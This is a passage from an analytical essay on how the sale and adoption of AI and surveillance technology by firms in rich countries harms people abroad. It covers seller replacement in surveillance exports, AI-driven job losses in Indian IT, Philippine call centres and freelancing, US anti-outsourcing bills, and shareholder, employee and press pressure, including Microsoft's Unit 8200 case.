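A company that is criticised for such a sale can reply that someone else would have made it. Whether this matters depends on how likely a replacement is and how much harm it would do. Let r be the chance that another seller steps in, and f the harm its product would do as a fraction of the original's. The share of the harm that a refusal prevents is then

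1 − r·f

If r is 0.9 and the replacement is just as harmful, refusing prevents 10 percent of the harm. If the replacement does half as much harm, refusing prevents 55 percent. If it does 20 percent more, refusing increases the harm by 8 percent.

Pakistan's firewall is close to that last case. The first version, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Sandvine pulled out in 2023, and the same year the Chinese company Geedge Networks supplied a more advanced version, which Amnesty believes is a commercial form of China's "Great Firewall". Sandvine's departure didn't leave Pakistan without a firewall, though Pakistan might have upgraded even if Sandvine had stayed.

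Governments can choose among many suppliers. In the table above, autocracies and weak democracies made about two-thirds of their deals with countries other than China and the United States. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also notes that many places use similar technology from Huawei's competitors. For an ordinary camera network, r is probably high.

The voluntary bans by American companies are a less direct test. Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data announced limits on whom they would sell to, starting with Microsoft in 2018. Microsoft stopped selling to police departments, Google to all governments, and IBM to certain kinds of regime. China's exports already leaned towards autocracies before 2018, which suggests that the bans did not create that tilt, though the estimate for those years is smaller and less certain. American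 exports leaned towards mature democracies before the bans, but that tilt disappears when the later years are included, so other American companies evidently kept selling to autocracies. Nobody has traced whether the customers that Microsoft, Google and IBM turned away found another supplier.

Carter and Carter's results count against the replacement argument, though they don't discuss it in these terms. Autocracies that received Huawei projects became more repressive than similar countries that didn't, which shouldn't have happened if they could all have bought equivalent equipment elsewhere. The recipients may already have been planning a crackdown, in which case they would have found another supplier. Or Huawei's low prices and cheap loans may have made the purchase possible. Its projects went disproportionately to poorer countries, and DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese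 surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) lists affordability among the reasons African leaders buy Chinese systems. If the cheapest seller withdrew, some of these governments would buy fewer cameras or wait longer for them.

The argument is also about one seller acting alone. If every supplier of an essential part refused, no replacement would be available. Export licensing tries to achieve this, but sellers can be hard to track because their names and owners can change. Datafusion was formerly called Trovicor and, before that, belonged to Nokia Siemens Networks, according to IETF's *Shadows of control*, slides on the Amnesty investigation. The executives behind another surveillance company, Nexa Technologies, later bought it.

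A company that has already installed a system may be harder to replace than one that is still bidding. Wakabi says African governments depend on their suppliers for maintenance and upgrades for years after the sale. A supplier that stopped this work could therefore weaken a system that police were abusing, at least until the government found another company to take over or rebuild it.

Even Geedge, the replacement in Pakistan, used components from Western suppliers in its firewall, namely Niagara Networks in the United States and Thales in France. If Geedge could easily buy equivalents in China, a refusal by those two companies would have caused only a short delay, but otherwise they had more power over the firewall than Sandvine did.

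## Work displaced in other countries

Like surveillance technology, software that takes over outsourced work can harm people while doing what its buyer wants. Workers lose their jobs because a client in another country finds the software cheaper.

### From a client's software to a lost job

Suppose the insurance company in Ohio buys an AI system that can answer half of its calls. When its contract with the Manila call centre comes up for renewal, it asks for half as many agents, or for the same number at a much lower price. The contractor first stops replacing people who leave, and may later lay others off. Agents who lose their jobs spend less in local shops and pay less tax, just as more people need help from the government.

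The Philippine outsourcing industry employs nearly two million people, generates more than 8 percent of the country's GDP, and gets about 70 percent of its work from North America, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026). One call-centre agent in Greater Manila told CNA that the job had put four children through private school. Some outsourced work is worse, and content moderators have sued over their conditions.

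AI may lower contractors' prices before it reduces their jobs. Clients of large Indian contractors such as Infosys and Wipro are demanding steep price cuts, and the contractors increasingly charge for results instead of hours worked, according to *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. A contractor paid by the hour loses income whenever AI speeds up its work, while one paid by result can keep some of the saving, at least until the client negotiates a lower fee.

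Some of the loss may be jobs that are never created, and no one can measure that loss yet. *AI could keep poor countries poor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that exporting office work has been one way for poor countries to grow richer, and that AI will probably end that option before countries such as Bangladesh can use it.

### Is the loss a market failure?

The wages that the call-centre staff lose stay with the insurance company or go to its customers as lower premiums, whereas nobody gains the sleep that a noisy bar's neighbours lose. In standard economic theory, a pecuniary externality like the lost wages is not a sign of market failure, because the buyer gains at least as much as the seller loses.

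Suppose the contract costs $10 million a year, all of it wages, and an AI system could do the same work for $4 million. The table shows three possible results, in millions of dollars a year.

| What happens to the staff | Company's gain | Staff's loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They find other work that pays $6 million | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| They keep the contract by cutting their price to $4 million | 6 | 6 | 0 |
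| They lose the contract and find no other work | 6 | 10 | −4 |

If the staff find other work, the world gets the calls answered and the new work as well. The company could compensate the staff for their whole loss and still be $2 million ahead. If the staff cut their price instead, $6 million moves from them to the company. The case in the last row can happen because of minimum wages, or because the contractor has office rent to pay, although standard theory predicts that people with no other work would cut their price before they lost the contract. The company gains $6 million in every case, so it has no financial reason to find out which case it is causing.

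The economists Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that the standard result also depends on people being able to insure themselves. A call-centre agent who earns $6,000 a year and has an even chance of falling to $3,000 can expect $4,500 on average. If each doubling of income is worth the same to the agent, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed income of $4,243. The risk costs the agent $257 a year on top of the expected loss, and nobody else receives that money.

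Private insurers are unlikely to cover job losses caused by AI. They would struggle to tell whether AI was the reason someone lost a job, insured people might look less hard for a new one, and thousands of claims could arrive at once. Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that where insurance is missing for such reasons, well-chosen taxes and subsidies could in principle make everyone better off. Their result supports setting up public insurance before the losses come, and perhaps slowing adoption, but it doesn't show that the Ohio company should pay or that the staff should get back everything they lost.

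The table is also open to a distributive objection. It counts every dollar equally, so moving $6 million from Filipino workers to an American company nets out to zero, but a dollar matters more to a poorer person. If each doubling of income is worth the same to everyone, a dollar is worth ten times as much to a person on $6,000 as to one on $60,000. This is a good reason to give money to poor people, but it applies equally to a farmer who never had a call-centre job, and the money could come from anyone rich.

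A specific duty on companies that adopt AI to compensate the workers they displace is harder to defend. Call centres in Manila won much of this work by charging less than American ones, and few people think Filipino agents owed the Americans compensation. If a company that buys AI must pay the workers it stops hiring, it is hard to see why a company that switches to cheaper labour shouldn't. The arguments for insurance and redistribution avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone having done wrong.

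### What American robots did to Mexico and Colombia

Rich countries installed factory robots long before chatbots, so economists have had time to study the effects abroad. They usually estimate the exposure of each part of a poorer country from the industries it depended on and how many robots those industries later installed in the United States. A town that exports car parts, for example, is more exposed to American robots than one that exports fruit.

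In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019) used Mexican export records from 2004 to 2014 and found that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered growth in Mexican exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. The increase over those years was about half a robot per thousand workers, so the real effect was probably nearer 3 percent. They found no effect on overall wage employment in Mexico, though the results differed between areas.

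In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) studied Mexican labour markets from 1990 to 2015 and found that American robots did reduce employment there. Both studies may be right, since Faber's covers 25 years and the other only ten. Workers may also have moved into jobs that served other customers.

Kugler, Kugler and colleagues (2020) used Colombian social security records that link individual workers to their employers, so they could study pay as well as jobs. Their paper, *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, covers 2011 to 2016 and finds that American robots lowered both employment and earnings in Colombia, as robot-made American goods replaced Colombian exports. Slides on later work by Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo (2025), *Robots Impacts in Developing Countries*, report that losses were largest among people who had to change industry or move, and were also greater for older and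 better-paid workers. This matters for the first row of the table, because "they find other work" may be true even if workers' incomes fall sharply.

All of these studies assume that exposed places didn't suffer for some other reason at the same time. Chinese competition could be one such reason, since it hit some of the same industries. Robots can also help foreign suppliers if the American factory grows and buys more parts. *Are robots in Michigan destroying jobs in Chihuahua?*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, argues that Mexico may lose more from its own difficulty in adopting new technology than from American robots.

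AI could affect services faster than robots affected manufacturing, because a client can end a call-center contract without building a factory. However, Indian programmers can use the same AI as their clients, which Mexican workers can't do with robots in Michigan.

### Indian IT services

India's outsourcing industry employs roughly 5.4 million people in software and back-office work. *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026) compares 13 listed IT companies by how much of their business is work that language models could help with. At the more exposed companies, annual staff growth fell from 8.3 percent to 3.1 percent after 2022. At the less exposed companies, which did engineering research, it stayed near 7.7 percent.

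The exposed companies were still growing, but more slowly. The statistical evidence that AI caused this is shaky. With all the data included, a typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.4 percentage points less growth, which could easily be chance. With only the better-quality data, the figure was 3.9 points and statistically significant. Because the estimate grows about tenfold when some data are dropped, it needs checking on more than these 13 companies. The slowdown may instead have happened because the exposed companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. However, these companies showed no such slowdown after an earlier wave of technology in 2015 and 2016, which supports the AI explanation.

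Newer headcounts conflict. The five largest companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). But the staffing firm Xpheno found that IT and engineering staff at leading companies fell 3 percent in 2026, according to Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026* (2026). The two counts may cover different employees or months. Experts quoted in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) warned against taking the increase as a sign that steady demand has returned.

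Neither count isolates the effect of AI. The industry has grown slowly for four years, and IANS's *India’s IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026) attributes this partly to weak client spending and geopolitical uncertainty. The slowdown began around the time ChatGPT came out, so the timing alone can't separate AI's effect from the others.

The largest numbers are forecasts. The bank Nomura expects AI-led price cuts to reduce Indian IT companies' revenue by 3 to 4 percent in the year to March 2027, though the pressure may ease within two or three quarters, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The Effective Altruism Forum post puts the industry's yearly revenue at $283 billion. If Nomura's forecast applied to the whole industry, clients would pay about $8 to $11 billion less. The ratings firm Crisil expects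 little growth in staff this year or next, according to *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (Sangeetha G, 2026).

AI may also create new work. *Indian IT industry wants to take on ‘unglamorous’ AI work* (Punit, 2026) reports that Indian companies are trying to earn money by installing and running AI for American clients. If this work takes fewer people, it might replace the lost revenue but not the jobs.

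### Philippine call centres

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this prediction with the growth of the Philippine industry. Contact centres there added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, taking the total to 1.68 million. These figures come from industry associations, which want to reassure clients and recruits, but nothing suggests that employment has in fact collapsed.

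The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that AI may have cost jobs even though total employment is growing. Companies may cut some positions while adding others, and without AI they might have hired more. The industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. The reduction of at least 360,000 isn't a reliable count of lost jobs, because the old target needed growth of about 9.6 percent a year and the industry grew by 3.7 percent in 2025. Punongbayan thinks the cut is partly a correction of an ambitious plan.

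*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue is rising while its job growth slows. The industry association has stopped making headcount its main goal and now wants to develop skills for AI and higher-value work, according to *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026). It forecasts revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion by 2028, up from $40 billion in 2025, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026).

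AI also makes the agents better at their jobs. Punongbayan cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems support workers solved per hour by 15 percent, with the largest gains for the least experienced. At that rate, 13 percent fewer workers could solve the same number of problems. The industry can keep all its workers only if lower costs bring in about 15 percent more work.

The harm may fall on people looking for a first job. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has lagged behind that of their peers in other occupations, mostly because employers hired fewer of them. The Stanford researchers who found this present it as early, descriptive evidence and don't claim that AI was the cause. If the same thing happened in Manila, the industry could keep growing for a while as its entry-level jobs disappeared.

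### Online freelancers

The clearest measured losses are among freelancers, because platforms such as Upwork record every job. On one leading platform, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily automate fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, according to a study summarised in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators came out.

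Effects on individual freelancers look smaller. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes a study in which writers and others in exposed occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. Highly rated freelancers also did worse, though the estimates for them weren't always statistically significant. These studies cover the first months of a technology that has since improved a lot, so they may be a poor guide to 2026.

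*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research which found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell, especially for short jobs, while demand for skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning rose. Novices in those fields lost work, so a Bangladeshi beginner with low rates would therefore have had trouble in either kind of work. The results pool freelancers from around the world, so they don't measure what share of the loss fell on poorer countries.

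Two small studies looked at such countries directly. *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, describes an "adoption bind" in which they rely on the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. There are far more freelancers than jobs, so a freelancer who works twice as fast with AI may soon have to charge less.

The other study, *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026), compared a model's predictions with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi. The model predicted large changes to writing, transcription, virtual assistance and software work, but a smaller threat to freelancers' livelihoods, partly because AI could save them time on unpaid tasks. The freelancers reported more competition, though some were less worried about losing work because they had learned new skills or used AI well. The survey probably missed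 people who had already given up freelancing, who might have reported worse effects.

Latif's model measures exposure, meaning which tasks AI could change. According to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026), a study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank also measures exposure, and warns that disruption may reach developing countries before the benefits do. Exposure scores are useful for deciding where to look for displaced work, but a highly exposed worker's pay might rise.

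On this evidence, AI has clearly taken some freelance work and has probably slowed hiring in Indian IT, but it has not yet reduced employment in Philippine call centres.

### Who could compensate the workers

Rich countries have long helped their own workers adjust to losing their jobs. From 1962 the US Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for retraining and income support for Americans who lost jobs to imports, though it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. The European Union has a similar fund for workers laid off in its member states. Neither was designed to help someone in Manila who loses a job because of an American or European company's decision.

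The Philippine government could help instead, but it would be losing tax revenue at the same time. It would also have to decide what to train people for. Punongbayan recommends tying training to jobs that employers need to fill, and judging it by whether people get and keep those jobs. If software takes over the simple tasks that recruits used to learn on, employers would also need to offer paid apprenticeships.

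A tax on foreign digital services could raise some of the money. The Philippines has charged 12 percent value-added tax on them since June 2025, so it collects tax when a Filipino pays for an American chatbot. But the insurance company buys its AI in Ohio, where the Philippines can't tax the sale. India's 6 percent levy on online advertising sold by foreign companies didn't cover this kind of purchase either, and India dropped it in 2025 amid pressure from the United States.

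The United States could tax the insurance company's AI system directly, but it would keep the revenue. The tax might also do harm, because officials in Washington would have trouble telling whether the staff had other work to go to. In the example above, a tax of more than $6 million would stop the company from switching, which would cost the world $2 million if the staff had other work and save it $4 million if they didn't.

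The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would have AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In one illustrative version, a company pays nothing until its yearly profit reaches 0.1 percent of the world's total output, then pays 1 percent of profits above that threshold, with much higher rates on still larger profits. The threshold is now roughly $110 billion, so a company that made $210 billion in profit would owe about $1 billion.

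That could become a lot of money if a few companies came to dominate the world economy, but it is badly suited to compensating call-centre workers. They may lose their jobs while the developer is still making a loss. Much of the gain also goes to the businesses that buy AI and to their customers, who would not have signed. The donations could go to any good cause, such as malaria nets, which might well help more people than compensating the call-centre staff.

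Development banks could lend the Philippines money for training or unemployment insurance. The government could then spend before its economy recovered, but Filipino taxpayers would have to repay the loan. Grants don't have to be repaid, but they depend on the goodwill of donor countries, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025.

No major AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, and no fund is known to have paid workers abroad for jobs they lost to AI.

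### American bills against outsourcing

Congress has been considering how to help workers who lose out when companies find cheaper labour, but only American workers. The most drastic proposal is the *Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio introduced in September 2025. An American company would pay a 25 percent tax on any payment to a foreign person for work that benefits American consumers, and could no longer deduct the payment from its taxable income.

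Together, the two measures would raise the after-tax cost of foreign labor by much more than 25 percent. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, $100 paid to a Manila contractor now costs a profitable American company $79 after tax. Under the bill it would cost $125. AI bought from an American supplier would still be deductible, so the company would save money by switching to AI priced at anything up to about $158. A bill meant to bring jobs home could therefore speed up the replacement of foreign workers by software. Some companies would hire Americans, but one that went abroad to save money may well choose AI if it costs less than American workers.

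Revenue from the tax would go into a fund that could be spent only on American training, apprenticeships and grants to states. Filipino workers would lose the contract and also, in effect, pay to retrain their competitors. Moreno said the bill would hit companies that hire foreigners "where it hurts", according to Rediff's *US Senator Proposes Tax On Companies That Hire Foreigners* (2025). The bill might also hurt some Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) describes it as effectively a tariff on services, which would raise companies' technology costs while they looked for trained workers at home.

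The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) has sponsors from both parties and treats AI differently. An employer that moved at least 30 percent of a call centre's work abroad would go on a public list and lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years. Companies would have to tell callers if they were talking to an AI or to someone abroad, and transfer them on request to a person in the United States. This would make AI somewhat less attractive, because companies would still need staff to take the transferred calls. Those staff would have to be in the United States, so the requirement would not restore any work to an agent in Manila who had lost it to a chatbot.

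The bill would also require a report on jobs lost to AI in the federal government's own call-centre work, but it wouldn't require anyone to count the jobs lost abroad.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, proposed rules of its own in March 2026. According to FCC documents, the proposals include limiting how many calls companies may send overseas and requiring call-centre workers to be proficient in American Standard English. The rules are partly meant to protect consumers. The commission blames foreign call centres for some of the robocalls that defraud Americans, and wants companies to handle sensitive information in the United States. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026) lists bringing call centres back to the country as a separate goal.

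None of these proposals has become law. Other senators blocked an attempt to pass the HIRE Act by unanimous consent, according to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments*. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. They may still reduce employment in the Philippines, because clients who fear restrictions could put off expanding there, as Punongbayan suggests. A drop in hiring there would then be partly caused by the bills, and people could easily mistake it for an effect of AI.

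An American senator would understandably rather protect a call-centre worker in Ohio than one in Manila, because the Ohio worker's loss is just as real and that worker votes. Brazilian mayors made a similar choice about sewage, but they mostly let pollution drift across their borders, whereas these bills would deliberately move losses to other countries.

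## Pressure from customers, investors, employees and the press

Some of the insurance company's customers, shareholders and staff can vote in Ohio, unlike the call-centre agents in Manila, and could object on the agents' behalf. A company needs these people's money or labour, so their pressure can give it a reason to prevent harms that no regulator covers, provided they hear about the harm and care enough to act.

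### How bad publicity becomes a cost

Publicity hurts a company only if someone documents a harm, the story reaches an audience the company depends on, and that audience threatens the company's revenue, recruitment or freedom from regulation. Suppose researchers document half of a chatbot's harms in some country, a fifth of those become known to such an audience, and a third of those lead to a sanction. One harm in thirty is then sanctioned. If the sanction is as large as the harm, publicity adds about 0.03 to the weight w, which on its own is too little to make the chatbot company spend anything.

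A scandal can cost a company much more than the harm behind it, though. If the average sanction were ten times the harm, the weight would be about 0.33 and the company would spend $12 million, but it would spend the money on preventing harms that attract press coverage. Newspapers may put a teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot on the front page but leave out a thousand slightly wrong diagnoses.

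Victims abroad usually need someone in the company's home country to take up their case. Ethiopian volunteers sent Facebook spreadsheets of dangerous posts, often without result. Haugen, an American with internal documents, raised the same problem before Congress.

### Sweatshop campaigns in Indonesia

The best measurements of the effects of such publicity come from Indonesian factories that made shoes and clothes for Nike, Reebok and Adidas in the 1990s. Major newspapers published almost nothing about Indonesian sweatshops in 1990, but coverage grew every year until it peaked in 1996. In *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, Harrison and Scorse (2005) used factory-level data to test whether pay rose faster where activists focused their attention.

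In 1990, textile, clothing and footwear exporters in Indonesia paid their production workers an average of $623 a year, $201 less than other exporters paid. By 1996 the gap had fallen to $19. Activism doesn't explain all of this change, because Indonesia's minimum wage also rose by almost 150 percent in dollar terms, and a higher minimum wage helps the lowest-paid workers most. Harrison and Scorse therefore compared foreign-owned and exporting plants in the districts that activists targeted with similar plants in the same industries elsewhere. Real wages rose 20 to 25 percent more in the targeted districts. Skilled workers' pay showed no such effect, which is consistent with the campaigns' focus on the worst-paid workers.

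In the final version of their study, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse found that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment, although critics had warned of job losses. They did find lower profits, less investment and more closures among smaller plants. Their working paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?* (2004), explains that hiring at the surviving plants made up for the closures, though this may not have helped workers whose own plants closed. Unlike the campaigns, the higher minimum wage reduced employment among unskilled workers.

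The gains went only to workers in foreign-owned or exporting plants. Domestic plants in the same industries, which had no well-known customer for campaigners to target, raised wages slightly less than other domestic manufacturers did. In AI, a moderator who works for Meta through a contractor is in a similar position to the Nike workers, but few people have heard of the insurance company in Ohio. It is also unclear whether the gains lasted, because Harrison and Scorse ended their analysis in 1996. The currency crisis of 1997 would have obscured any effect of the campaigns.

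### Naming companies in an audit

In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The test faces belonged to members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and the auditors published the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* found that within seven months each company had released a new version, and error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

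Raji and Buolamwini (2019) also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5 percent. Amazon's rate was close to the roughly 35 percent that IBM and Face++ had in the first audit. This suggests that being named matters, because Amazon and Kairos could also have read that audit and fixed the same fault. But nobody had measured those two companies earlier, so they may have been improving as well. The named companies also knew exactly which test they would be judged on.

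This was a favourable case for publicity because the fault was easy to measure, the repair was fairly cheap, and the repair was a shared safeguard that benefited users in Senegal as well as the United States. In a 2023 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, Raji and Buolamwini write that the real-world effect of audits is still hard to establish. An auditor could try the same method on language gaps by publishing, every few months, how often each leading chatbot refuses dangerous requests in Hausa or Burmese, but developers might improve only in the languages tested.

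### Users, advertisers and business customers

Users seldom leave a service together. In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept new privacy terms, and millions of people in India and elsewhere downloaded rival apps. WhatsApp postponed the change by three months and then went ahead. Most people stayed because a messaging app is only useful if their friends are on it. A chatbot is easier to give up, but users who don't know that an answer was wrong have no reason to leave.

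Customers also need a better alternative before they will leave. Koo, an Indian rival to Twitter, was available in many Indian languages but closed in 2024 after it failed to find a buyer. Local AI developers such as the maker of Sarvam-M may do better, since they can build on free models from abroad. If a local company wins customers by being safer in Tamil, a foreign company that neglects safety in Tamil loses revenue. This pressure barely exists for Lao, because hardly any companies compete to serve its speakers.

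Advertisers are fewer and better organised than users. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in a boycott that American civil rights groups organised over hate speech. Facebook's revenue that quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier. It had over eight million advertisers, and the famous brands that left made up a small share of sales. Most advertisers were small businesses with few other cheap ways to find customers. Facebook made some concessions, such as creating a senior civil rights post, but these mainly concerned the United States.

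A boycott can also cost a company a lot of money without changing what it does. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and cut its moderation staff, advertising revenue fell by about half. Musk had taken the company private, so no public shareholders could object, and he told the advertisers who had left not to come back. In 2024 the company, by then called X, sued an advertisers' association over the boycott, and the association shut down the programme that set its members' standards on harmful content. The model of safety spending assumes that the owner cares about losing money, but Musk apparently cared more about other things.

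Business customers have more influence over an AI developer than individual users do, because they can write conditions into a contract. A hospital group in Nairobi could refuse to license a medical chatbot until the developer published its error rate in Swahili, because its own patients would suffer from the errors and might blame the hospital. Few buyers have a similar reason to protect people outside their own organisation. In 2022 the British government told its departments to stop installing Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites. Members of parliament had raised the treatment of Uyghurs, but the government's stated reason was Britain's own security, and the decision didn't affect what the manufacturers could sell to police in Xinjiang.

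### Investors and founder control

Shareholders in an American company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Such proposals aren't binding, but the company may feel pressure to take them seriously (Attanayake 2026, *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies*). A large vote in favor shows managers that investors expect lawsuits, fines or lost customers, or object on moral grounds.

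At Microsoft's annual meeting in December 2025, 27.48 percent of votes supported a report on its data operations in countries with poor human rights records, and 26.34 percent supported a report on how well it checks for human rights abuses, according to Microsoft. The first proposal asked about the risk that governments would use the company's technology for surveillance or repression, according to GeekWire. Norway's $2 trillion wealth fund voted for a human rights report against management's advice, according to Adomaitis in *Norway wealth fund to vote for human rights report at Microsoft AGM*. Both proposals lost, but their support was high for proposals that management opposed.

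The second proposal returns to the ballot on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors are an order of Catholic nuns and 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). That is about 0.01 percent of a company worth around $3 trillion. The sponsors can't threaten Microsoft by selling their shares, so they depend on persuading much larger funds.

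Shareholders may soon lose the right to submit proposals to companies. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, proposed abolishing the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leaving the matter to state law and each company's governing documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right through 2027, but other companies may not follow (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

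Founders who control the votes can ignore the other shareholders. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies, police forces and immigration authorities, three founders hold a class of shares that gives them 49.999999 percent of the votes. In June 2026 Palantir's shareholders voted on a proposal from another order of nuns for the company to publish an assessment of its products' effects on human rights. The nuns were mainly concerned with how American agencies used the software, for instance to track immigrants. The proposal got 13 percent of the vote.

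Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which supported the nuns, calculates that 56 percent of shareholders other than insiders voted for the proposal, assuming that every insider voted against it. If the calculation is right, outsiders cast less than a quarter of all the votes, so the proposal would have lost heavily even if they had all supported it. Palantir still refuses to do the assessment, saying its confidentiality agreements prevent it. The nuns filed the proposal again in October 2026, this time also citing attacks on civilians in Gaza and the deaths of children in Iran.

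Some large investors have pressed Palantir, mainly over harm within the United States. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, written on behalf of pension funds with about $311 billion, concerns the company's work for American immigration authorities. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its Palantir shares. None of this visibly hurt the business, and revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 85 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary*.

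### Employees

Experienced AI engineers are expensive to replace and can easily find work at a competitor, so a company has reason to listen when they object. They also know things that outsiders don't. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had in effect spoken for people in other countries, who were the most likely to be under those drones.

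Neither result lasted. Palantir took over much of the work, and American forces used its Maven system in the war against Iran, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). In February 2025 Google removed the promise from its published principles. By then it had also become more willing to fire workers who protested. In 2024 it fired dozens after sit-ins against Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

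Staff with less bargaining power risk more by speaking up. A moderator who works for a contractor in Nairobi may know better than anyone at headquarters which harmful Amharic posts the platform misses, but the company can replace that person cheaply. If AI makes engineers at headquarters easier to replace too, their protests may become less effective.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft workers had been objecting to the company's contracts with the Israeli military since 2024. In May 2025, three months after an Associated Press investigation, Microsoft acknowledged that it had sold AI and cloud services to the military during the war in Gaza. The company said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used the services to target or harm people there, according to the AP story in Fortune.

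On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Israel's military signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The system could take in millions of calls a day. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

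Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibit this kind of surveillance. That month, current and former workers and local activists set up a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. The company fired four workers who had taken part in protests.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s reporting, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore switched off particular storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry, but Smith said the company's work protecting Israel from cyberattacks would continue. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (June 2026), the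 ministry still gets Microsoft software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. A year after the protest camp, its organisers were still demanding that the company cut its remaining ties (KIRO 7, *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties*, 2026).

It is hard to say which kind of pressure led Microsoft to act. More than a year of staff protest had not stopped the service, and Microsoft acted within two months of the article, which suggests that detailed evidence persuaded it. But the *Guardian* had obtained leaked Microsoft documents, so some insiders probably helped the newspaper. The law may also have mattered. The data was stored in Europe, and the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, as cited by The Decoder, reported concern at Microsoft about legal and regulatory risks there.

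The people whose calls were in the archive may have gained very little. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the *Guardian* report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Under the replacement formula, Microsoft's refusal prevented none of the harm if Amazon was certain to step in with an equally harmful service. The refusal did interrupt the unit's work, and it might make other companies hesitate before accepting such a customer.

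Companies might also conclude that acting on a scandal is expensive. *Globes* reported that the defence ministry had moved much of its computing to Amazon and Google and wanted a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one ended in late 2026. Both Amazon and Google had built data centres in Israel under the Nimbus contract, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators.

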